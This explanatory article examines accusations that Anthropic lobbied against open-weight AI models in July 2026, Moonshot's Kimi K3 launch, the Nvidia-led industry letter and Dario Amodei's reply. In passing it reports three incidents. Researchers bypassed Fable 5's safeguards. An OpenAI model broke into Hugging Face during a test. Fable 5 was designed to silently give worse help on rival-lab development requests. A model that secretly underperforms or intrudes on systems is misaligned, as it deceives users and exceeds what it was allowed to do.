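# Did Anthropic Try to Restrict Open-Weight AI? The Accusations and Dario Amodei's July 2026 Reply

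## Open-weight models and the events of July 2026

In July 2026 critics accused Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, of lobbying the US government to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic sells access to its models but doesn't release them for download, and open-weight models compete with them, often at a far lower price. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The dispute flared after a Chinese start-up, Moonshot AI, announced an open-weight model that performed close to the best American ones. Officials in Washington were already considering measures against Chinese AI.

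### What publishing the weights changes

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well and, in later stages, follows instructions the way its developer wants. To produce an answer, a computer runs the user's text through a long series of calculations with the weights. The program that does this is fairly short, but the weights are expensive to produce. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

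Developers of closed models do not release the model's weights. When a user sends Claude a request, computers belonging to Anthropic or one of its cloud partners run the model and return only the answer. The developer can therefore charge for every request, monitor for misuse, close accounts and quickly replace the model with a corrected version.

The developer of an open-weight model posts the file for download instead. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes such models as cheaper and more flexible for users, who don't have to pay for an interface that the developer controls, "but also harder to control once released". A hospital or law firm can run one on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone else. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a law firm's commentary on the dispute, lists sensitive data analysis,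 regulated work and authorised security testing among the professional uses that make open models important. Users can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on their own examples. In most cases they pay only for the computing, with no fee to the developer. A copy on a company's own disk keeps working even if the developer raises its prices, retires the model or goes out of business.

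An incident that summer showed why a customer might care about this independence. During a test, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish and download open models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with a closed American model, but the model's safeguards blocked the request as a hacking attempt. Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own infrastructure with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

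People with worse intentions have the same freedom, and the developer loses most of its control over the model. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) summarises Amodei's argument that after release, developers can no longer revoke access, update safety guardrails or prevent misuse. The developer receives no record of how a copy on someone else's computer is used. Refusals are trained into the weights, so further training can weaken or remove them. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and the old file stays in circulation.

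Supporters of open weights accept much of this. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter at the centre of the July dispute, says that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The International AI Safety Report 2026 likewise found misuse harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. People disagree about how much this matters when closed models have failures too. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) holds that open-weight systems are "not inherently less secure" than closed ones, and Anthropic's recent experience gives that view some support. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026), published in Fortune, reports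 that Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time. The US government then temporarily placed export controls on the model. Closed weights had not prevented the failure, but they left a company in charge of access, and the government could order that company to act.

### "Open-weight" and "open-source"

Most people in the July dispute used these terms interchangeably, but strictly they have different meanings. "Open-source" comes from software, where it requires a developer to share the source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, found that this requirement did not apply neatly to AI. The organisation recalls in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that nobody had a clear answer to what the preferred form for modifying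 an AI system was.

Its answer came in October 2024. As BigDATAwire (2024) reported, an open-source AI system must come with the complete code for training and running it, its weights and settings, and a full account of how the developer processed and filtered the data. The developer need not release the training data itself. An open-weight release can include much less. With the weights alone, outsiders can run and alter a model, but they cannot see how the developer made it or recreate it from scratch.

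Licences differ as well. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the licence for Moonshot's July model in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It requires some businesses that sell access to AI models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. The requirement applies if the business and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months. Open-source licences do not single out a class of user in this way. Willison credits Moonshot for calling the model "open weight" in its materials, though the press release that Gordon quotes called it the company's "most powerful open-source coding model". Officials, executives and reporters in this dispute nearly always mean open-weight models when they speak of open-source AI.

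### Anthropic and Kimi K3

By mid-2026 Anthropic was one of the leading sellers of closed models, along with OpenAI and Google, and was preparing for a stock market listing that Axios thought might value it at a trillion dollars. It sold Fable 5 to the public but provided Mythos 5, a more capable related model, only to a small number of enterprises, in a programme meant to help makers of critical infrastructure find and fix flaws in their software.

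Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. The company was much smaller than its American rivals. Gordon puts its annual recurring revenue at more than $200 million and its valuation in May at more than $20 billion. But Silicon Valley companies had already used its earlier models. Cursor, which makes programming tools, had used one to help build its coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash used another for what its chief technology officer called "lower-level work".

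K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4, another large Chinese open-weight model. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 uses only 104 billion parameters at a time. The model contains 896 groups of weights, known as experts, and selects 16 of them for each token (a short piece of text, often part of a word). Each answer therefore takes far less computation than the total parameter count suggests.

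Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), placed the model behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall and ahead of the other models the company tested. Outside rankings were similar. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that it scored 57.1 on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, fourth in the world, and ranked first on a leaderboard for building web pages, which no open model had led before. According to Gordon, analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027.

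K3's price drew as much attention as its scores. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. K3 was still expensive by Chinese standards. Gordon gives prices of $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4.

Moonshot offered K3 through its apps and paid service for eleven days before publishing the promised weights on 27 July, so most of the argument took place before anyone outside the company could download the model. Even then, few people could run it at home, because the files came to 1.56 terabytes and Moonshot recommended 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. If many American customers reach the largest open models through hosting companies, a rule aimed at those companies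 would affect the customers without removing the weights from the internet.

### From 16 to 27 July

The political quarrel began within days of the launch. On Sunday 19 July David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, wrote on X that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". The next day, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Axios wrote that parts of the government had tried to bring in de facto bans before, and that K3 had revived the effort. US officials also accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Fable 5, which Moonshot denied.

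On Friday 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations signed the letter defending open weights. Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models as Anthropic does, signed over the weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Anthropic was not among them.

The New York Times published its report on lobbying on 25 July, and The Business Times republished it a day later as *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI as China closes gap* (2026). Five people close to the discussions told The New York Times that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied regulators in Washington, "raising concerns about Chinese open-source AI models".

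Amodei replied on Monday 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. In a post on Anthropic's website, he rejected a ban on open-weight models and asked instead for tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale copying of closed models' abilities, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* described him as trying to "draw a narrow line" between opposing bans and supporting tougher controls on the most powerful systems.

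### Four claims about what Anthropic wanted

A statement such as "Anthropic wants to restrict open models" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

The accusation can mean that Anthropic sought a categorical ban, a rule forbidding all open-weight models regardless of who makes them or what they can do. Such a rule would stop Nvidia and Mistral from publishing weights, as well as Moonshot. Amodei directly denies this claim, and one authentic record of Anthropic asking for such a rule would refute him.

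Restricting open-weight AI can also mean banning Chinese models while leaving American and European open models alone. In July, officials were discussing something much closer to this. A denial that covers only open-weight models "as a category" would not rule out such a ban. But Amodei went further and wrote that banning US businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing to stop misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Just Security was unpersuaded and saw his position on copying as an indirect way to shut out Chinese competitors.

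Some rules would amount to a de facto ban because they set conditions that developers or users of open-weight models could not in practice meet. According to Axios, the White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. A hosting company that could not give the guarantee would have to drop the model, although no law prohibited it. A safety test could have the same effect if it required developers to be able to withdraw a model after release. Whether a rule amounts to a de facto ban depends on what it would require and who could comply, so Anthropic's statements about its intentions cannot settle the question.

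The mildest version of the accusation is that Anthropic only warned of risks. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had "sounded the alarm" about cheaper Chinese models, and the lobbying report's phrase "raising concerns" is no stronger. Amodei does not dispute that he has warned about open-weight models, and he warns about them again in the post. Warning an official about a danger is different from asking for a ban. But the officials who heard such warnings in July worked in an administration that was already weighing restrictions, and a warning could have strengthened the case for restrictions even if Anthropic never proposed a remedy.

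## The charges against Anthropic and who made them

Most of Anthropic's critics spoke of regulatory capture without choosing between these four claims. Regulatory capture means that an industry's leading firms shape regulation to serve their own interests, often by burdening competitors. The term is broad enough to cover both a private request for a ban and a speech about risk.

In its strongest form, the critics' argument is that rules that make publishing weights slower, more expensive or legally risky help closed labs, even if everyone behind them cares only about safety. A closed lab can charge for every query because nobody else can offer its model. When another developer publishes weights of similar quality, many hosting companies can sell access to that model and some customers can run it themselves, so prices fall. A large lab can also afford tests and lawyers more easily than a start-up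 can. Axios wrote in July 2026 that closed labs "stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight models". Amodei acknowledged that month, Axios reported, that a ban would shield American labs from competition, though he denied that this was his goal.

Some critics tied the incentive to the stock market. OODA Loop's *Open models for AI were inevitable* reproduces part of a July opinion article about the planned listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. The article argued that the valuations both companies hoped for assumed extraordinary profit margins, and that the fastest-growing threat to those margins came from models that other companies gave away. An incentive of this size is a reason to look closely at what Anthropic asked for, but it cannot show what that was.

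### Accusations before 2026

Bill Gurley, a general partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, was attacking regulatory capture in AI and praising open source by September 2023, according to Fortune's *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (2023). In March 2025 the technology writer Malik (2025) quoted him telling American AI companies to stop "hanging out in DC begging for protection from competition". Malik said Gurley was referring to lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic for controls on Chinese competitors. This was an early form of the claim that Anthropic wanted to keep Chinese rivals out. Malik didn't specify whether the controls concerned chips or models, and Gurley did not mention open weights in the quoted remark.

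Nvidia made that connection in August 2025. In an interview on the Big Technology podcast, Amodei had called the debate about open source a "red herring" and angrily denied wanting to control the whole industry. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source will only stifle innovation" and make AI less safe and less democratic. Lichtenberg (2025) printed the statement in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. Nvidia did not identify a bill, meeting or document in the statement, and could have meant a ban or merely burdensome rules.

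Anthropic stood by its public submission in favour of export controls and said that Amodei had argued for a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too. Its answer largely did not address open source. The two companies already had a commercial quarrel when Nvidia raised the issue, because export controls limit where Nvidia can sell its chips.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, joined in that October. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Anthropic had publicly supported state AI laws, so this charge had a factual basis that could be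 checked. But Sacks was objecting to state regulation in general and did not mention open-weight models. A critic citing his post as evidence about open-weight models would have to show that the state laws particularly burdened their developers.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, made the bluntest accusation of the year. In November Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out by AI without substantial human intervention. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut posted in alarm. LeCun told Murphy that he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture and were using "dubious studies so that open-source models are regulated out of existence". *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the exchange.

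LeCun alleged that Anthropic was trying to end open models altogether, either through an explicit ban or through rules nobody could meet. He based this on Anthropic's report, of which he had a low opinion. The attackers in that report had used Claude, a closed model, so the incident was primarily a failure of Anthropic's own safeguards. LeCun may have been right that the report would frighten legislators into restricting open models, but he inferred from a warning that this was Anthropic's purpose.

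### Permission to release a model

Sacks made a more specific charge on the All-In podcast on 27 March 2026. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign site, quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models". Under such a regime, he said, a company would have to ask the government before releasing a new model or selling advanced chips anywhere in the world. Sacks conceded that Anthropic's reasons might be ideological, but he still called the result regulatory capture because it "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome".

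This claim of a de facto ban is much easier to test than a claim about motives. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Anthropic soon afterward, in June, proposed a standing government power to block the release of frontier models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a developer's global revenue. The proposal covered both closed and open models. It supports Sacks's description of a permission system, at least for the most capable models, but he did not offer evidence on how heavily such a system would burden open-weight developers.

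Late that month, a 2023 clip began circulating on X in which Amodei told US senators that the open release of frontier models was going down a dangerous path. Noqta's *Amodei's Open-Source AI Warning Resurfaces, Igniting an 'Incumbent Moat' Backlash* (2026) counted more than 5,000 posts. One widely shared post said Anthropic's preferred rules risked "turning AI safety into a moat for incumbents" and making access to the best AI a matter of permission. A more sympathetic poster agreed that Amodei had a real point about the risks but saw "an obvious business problem", since strong open models weaken Anthropic's pricing power. The clip showed that Amodei had warned about open models for years, but the posters added the claim about a commercial motive.

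Other critics focused on how often Anthropic warned about AI. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) carried a Financial Times analysis of company statements, social media posts and articles from that year. About five words in every thousand from Anthropic or Amodei related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The count suggests that Anthropic's warnings were more than occasional remarks, but it covers every kind of AI risk, so it cannot show how much of this language was about open weights.

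Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, suggested that a "too dangerous" label might be good marketing for a frontier company. He was discussing Anthropic's Mythos model in Bloomberg Technology's *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label* (2026). In July, four days after the launch of Kimi K3, he said in *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing, and the Future* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) that the industry needed competition, not consolidation. Delangue had his own interest in the matter, since his company depends on people publishing models. His complaint about marketing was milder than Sacks's or LeCun's, because a company can exaggerate danger to impress customers without asking the government for anything.

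### The accusations after Kimi K3

Sacks used K3 to argue that regulation at home was helping China. On 17 July he complained on X that America was "tying itself in knots", partly through the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. In a statement to Axios he blamed "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". Two days later he accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He called those labs "already a duopoly" by revenue and said they had "laid their cards on the table", according to Axios.

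By then Sacks was alleging an intention to remove competitors, a much stronger charge than his March argument about the effect of a permission system. He offered no document to support it in the quoted post. An anonymous source in the same article said that labs or their allies had repeatedly proposed a ban, but did not name Anthropic.

Critics in July often treated Anthropic and OpenAI as one party, so it is hard to tell whose conduct they meant. Some of the harshest language about open weights came from OpenAI. Its head of strategic futures, Dean W. Ball, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Attributing that phrase to "the closed labs" as a group would be unfair to Anthropic.

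In a Washington Post article quoted in Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026), Gurley argued that nearly everyone in the AI economy had a reason to prefer an open foundation, except Anthropic and OpenAI, "whose fortunes depend on keeping it closed". His claim about who gains fit OpenAI less well than Anthropic, because OpenAI had released open-weight models the year before.

After OpenAI and Google signed the industry letter defending open weights, the critics could single Anthropic out. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* collected their posts. Sacks wrote of Anthropic, "They won't stop until they kneecap open source", and told the rest of the industry to watch the company "like a hawk". Gurley said Anthropic was reluctant because open weights compete with its "corporate economic strategy". Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, tagged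 Claude in a post saying it was interesting to see who had not signed.

The new evidence in all three posts was the missing signature, which is weak evidence because a company can decline to endorse a letter either because it wants open models banned or because it disagrees with some of the letter's arguments. OpenAI and Google had not signed on the first day either. *The real AI doomsday scenario?*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, went further, claiming that if Amodei had his way, open-source models would go to "software jail, never to be seen again". The article in effect accuses him of wanting a categorical ban, and it bases this on his repeated warnings.

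Critics also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy for complaining about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. They told Axios that distillation was a standard part of AI development, and that Anthropic was an awkward messenger after paying $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. Some advocates of open models made another claim about a de facto ban. They told Axios that if officials treated distillation as theft of intellectual property, the resulting rules could restrict even models whose developers had not copied anyone.

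### What start-ups and researchers stood to lose

The largest group of critics was companies that used open models. On 22 July, the newly formed Little Tech Association sent letters to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science chief Michael Kratsios. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 start-ups backed the letters, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton.

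The signatories asked the administration to use targeted safeguards and avoid a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models. They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. In that warning, they did not accuse Anthropic of having asked for a ban. Constantin said this was the first time Silicon Valley's "little guys" had organised against the industry's giants.

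The businesses that forecast hundreds of failures had an obvious stake in the decision, but they did depend on cheap models. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* cites Lindy, an AI assistant whose makers replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model. An American founder told the paper's author that open models had cut his personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing. Newcomer, a venture capital newsletter, listed Baseten and Fireworks, which run models for other companies, among the American businesses already benefiting from low-cost Chinese releases. Without such models, these companies would lose the product they sell as well as a cheap input.

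How much a ban would have hurt start-ups depends on what they could have used instead. In July 2026, the American open models included Nvidia's Nemotron models and the first model from Thinking Machines, which was founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati and had just released it. But Axios judged the powerful American alternatives "limited at best" compared with cheaper, more practical Chinese ones. If that was right, many start-ups would have had to return to closed models, at least for a while, and pay what Anthropic and OpenAI charged.

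Researchers had a different reason to worry, because they can study an open model more freely than a closed one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argued that the problem had begun before anyone proposed a ban. Training a new frontier model cost billions of dollars, and universities whose work had made these systems possible could barely access the best of them. On this view, Anthropic contributed to the concentration of power simply by keeping its research and models in-house.

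### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026 Anthropic's customers learned how quickly they could lose a closed model. The company launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The order covered non-citizens living in the United States, including members of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not practically check users' nationality across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone.

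Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department agreed to relax the controls on Mythos after two weeks. Axios reported that the two models were offline for nearly three weeks.

On 14 June, while the models were still off, the security researcher Niels Provos published the fullest version of the argument from this episode, *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs* (Provos, 2026). He starts from the software engineering principle that a company should be able to keep the exact version of any component it has tested. It can do this with a compiler or a database, but with a closed model, the vendor or a government can change the price, refusals, behaviour or availability while the customer's code stays the same. Provos would use closed models to write code that people can review afterwards, but not in systems that serve users directly. For those he recommends open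 weights, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

Provos's example shows a danger of depending on a vendor, but it offers little evidence about lobbying. Anthropic had opposed the order, was no more independent of Washington than its customers were, and also lost the use of its best product. Provos also recognised that his remedy gives customers independence only if they hold the weights, since renting an open model through Z.ai's own service merely exchanges one foreign vendor for another.

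A second episode in the same essay reflects worse on Anthropic, because the company made the decision itself. Fable 5's system card, the document describing its testing and safeguards, disclosed that the model would give less effective help with requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, the company switched within days to a visible fallback, in which a less capable model answers. Provos compared the original measure to a compiler that produces slightly faulty programs whenever it detects a potential rival. An engineer who got a bad answer could not tell an ordinary mistake from "a vendor protecting its lead".

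Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that both the US government and Anthropic had shown their power to restrict what others could do with frontier models. The analyst Evans (2026) asked how anyone could build a company around a model "that could be turned off tomorrow", and expected more use of open source. Developers told The Information that they had built on Fable 5 and been hurt when it was turned off. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the order as proof that customers could not rely on American models.

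Critics could also use Anthropic's response to the shutdown against it. The company had called the order disproportionate and argued that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. The Next Web pointed out that defenders of open weights make much the same argument about Chinese models, saying that a ban would take the tool from people who follow the rules and leave the capability available to others. But the article also supplied Anthropic's best answer, which is that it wanted to keep selling a model it could still monitor and withdraw, and that this is consistent with worrying about models nobody can withdraw.

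### Critics who allege no plot

Some defenders of open models thought the danger came mainly from Washington. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had offered newspapers an article on the issue a month before K3. They turned it down, and he and his co-author published it themselves, as Lambert and Xu (2026) explain in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. The Open Source Initiative made a similar argument in July in *Openness Made All of This Possible*. It accepted that more care over releases was sensible, and asked officials to consider the drawbacks of restrictions before imposing them.

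Lambert thinks people overstate the risks of open weights, and that the alarm after Mythos rested on two mistaken assumptions. The first was that open models would soon match Mythos, as though the gap between open and closed models were fixed. The second was that anyone who downloaded such a model could use it fully, whereas he argues that a serious attacker would also need a lot of computing power and supporting software. Both objections could hold even if Anthropic acted in good faith. K3, an open model, weakened the first objection within months by coming closer to the frontier than most analysts had expected. The second held up better, given the hardware K3 needs.

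*6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026), published four days before K3's launch, called the moment the most serious test yet of whether open-source AI could survive. Lambert had seen several waves of hostile rhetoric pass since ChatGPT's release, but this time the government had already acted against closed models, with little oversight, and could do something similar to open ones. Willison also thought it reasonable to fear a ban after what had happened to Fable 5. Officials had switched off an American company's best model over the company's objections, so they did not need its encouragement to act against a Chinese one.

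## The industry letter and Amodei's reply

The companies that organised the July letter shared Lambert's worry about Washington. On Friday 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues over three pages for supporting open-weight models and against "premature restrictions" on them. Amodei replied three days later, after a weekend in which Anthropic's missing signature had drawn attention.

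Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, noted that the letter did not mention China or Moonshot and appealed instead to American competitiveness. China was an awkward subject for the signatories because the strongest open models were Chinese. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model than K3, scored 53.9. A week before the letter, President Xi Jinping had praised openness in AI at a conference in Shanghai and attacked the overuse of national security arguments. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, thought this was a real problem for the American coalition, because Xi and Huang were now making much the same case from rival countries.

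### What the signatories argued

The letter starts with the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose founders rejected the common belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source programs now support most of the internet and run inside systems that the US military and federal agencies depend on. The signatories think AI presents a similar choice, and that America's lead will depend less on any single frontier model than on how widely AI spreads through factories, hospitals, farms and small businesses.

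Nvidia and its co-signatories first argue that open weights let a start-up or university build on an advanced model without training one itself or paying "frontier-model prices for every task". It can save the most expensive models for the hardest problems and use small, specialised ones for the rest. The signatories also expect competition to spread from model developers to cloud services, chips and applications, and to bring down costs. Michele Catasta, a signatory and president of the programming company Replit, said Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*.

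The signatories also want customers to have more control over their data and models, much as Provos argued in June after the Fable 5 shutdown.

The letter is bolder on security. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They say attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. Closed models, they add, can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and depending on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They also argue that many more researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* read this as a direct answer to the closed labs, whose own case centred on security.

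A paragraph near the end covers distillation, which the signatories call a common way to improve and evaluate models. They ask officials not to confuse it with misappropriation. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for those cases. Willison found this the only surprising part of the letter. That week the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had written that "open source is not open season on American IP". TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* quotes Bessent threatening offenders with sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations with which trade in covered goods and technology needs a licence.

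The requests are modest. The signatories ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They also ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, but do not explain what would make a restriction premature.

The signatories also take no clear position on mandatory testing before release. They favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which fits poorly with testing a model before it has harmed anyone, but they praise rigorous evaluation in the same sentence. A company could sign and still want the government to vet powerful models, as Google did. Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, had just outlined a plan that resembled a proposal for an independent regulator to vet AI models, and was due in Washington that week to promote it, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Never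 Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*. Anthropic's support for testing therefore cannot by itself explain why the company did not sign.

### Who signed, and when

The first version of the letter had 25 signatories. Tom's Hardware grouped them into chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software and security companies, venture funds, and a few model developers. The developers (Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI and Reflection) all already published model weights, and according to Tom's Hardware, none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model.

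Press reports give very different totals for the Nvidia letter's signatories because the organisers kept adding names. The list had 32 names by Friday evening. By early Monday it had 50, according to Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026). Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* gives 77 by 28 July. PPC Land, a marketing news site, also gives 77 but dates it to 24 July, when the letter had far fewer signatories. Microsoft's web page for the letter gave a total of more than 270 on 3 August.

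OpenAI backed the letter before Google did. Its president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", though he avoided saying outright that he opposed a ban. On the day of the letter, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "glad to see" the support for open weights. TechRadar found OpenAI among the backers when Google was not yet one of them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then endorsed the letter and pointed to Gemma, its family of open-weight models, which Hassabis said users had downloaded more than 300 million times.

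Both companies could sign the letter fairly easily. It defended publishing open models, which they already did alongside selling closed ones, and it did not commit them to publishing more. Signing did not necessarily change their behaviour in private either. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions claims that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights after signing.

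Amazon's name was also missing from the letter on Monday but had appeared by 2 August, which made Anthropic's absence even more noticeable. Nvidia had meanwhile launched a second initiative, the Open Secure AI Alliance. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that the alliance wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The Next Web counted 37 members at its launch, and Anthropic was not one of them.

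### Amodei's denial and his two fears

Amodei's post appeared late on Monday 27 July. He begins with reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and with the accusation that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business. He says that anyone familiar with his past writing should know he does not consider such bans useful. He then denies that Anthropic has ever "advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

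Amodei also writes that open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities are a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He does not say in the body of the post where dangerous capabilities begin, or whether Kimi K3, the model that started the argument, has them, so readers cannot tell whether it counts as a public good.

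In the post as published by Anthropic, Amodei mainly argues about which dangers a ban would reduce. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat of this kind. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether such a government publishes its weights or whether American businesses use them. The most dangerous model may be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

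His other fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He does think open weights increase these risks, because developers lose control of the weights after release. But a ban on use by American businesses would not reduce the risk of attacks, because the people planning them are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses and would download the weights anyway.

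This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but Amodei tests the ban only against his own "most serious national security concerns", and officials had others. The White House's idea of making American hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models suggests that it feared for the companies using them. Huang called talk of Chinese backdoors a misconception, according to Tom's Hardware. Amodei does not discuss the subject in the body of his post. He also does not mention that Chinese labs might earn money from American customers, which could help those labs train the stronger models he fears. A supporter of a ban could accept his whole argument and still want one for either reason.

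### What he wants instead

Amodei proposes limits on chips as the most direct answer to the danger from authoritarian governments. He argues that the United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China and should act against smuggling. He relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. China makes few advanced chips, so by this reasoning it cannot overtake American models without American hardware.

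Distillation weakens that barrier because copying a stronger model's abilities takes far less computing than training from scratch. Amodei believes it can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it. He therefore asks for government action against industrial-scale distillation, Anthropic's term for large, unauthorised extraction of a closed model's outputs. In a footnote that PPC Land describes, he admits that Anthropic can often identify the accounts responsible only after they have collected a great deal of output. The operators use large numbers of fake accounts, so he thinks no company can solve the problem alone.

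Many of the companies Amodei has in mind also release open-weight models. He says this matters far less than their backing from an authoritarian state, but penalties for copying would still fall on developers of open models. The Decoder reports that critics object to both policies because they consider distillation a legitimate technique and expect chip controls to speed up the growth of China's own chip industry.

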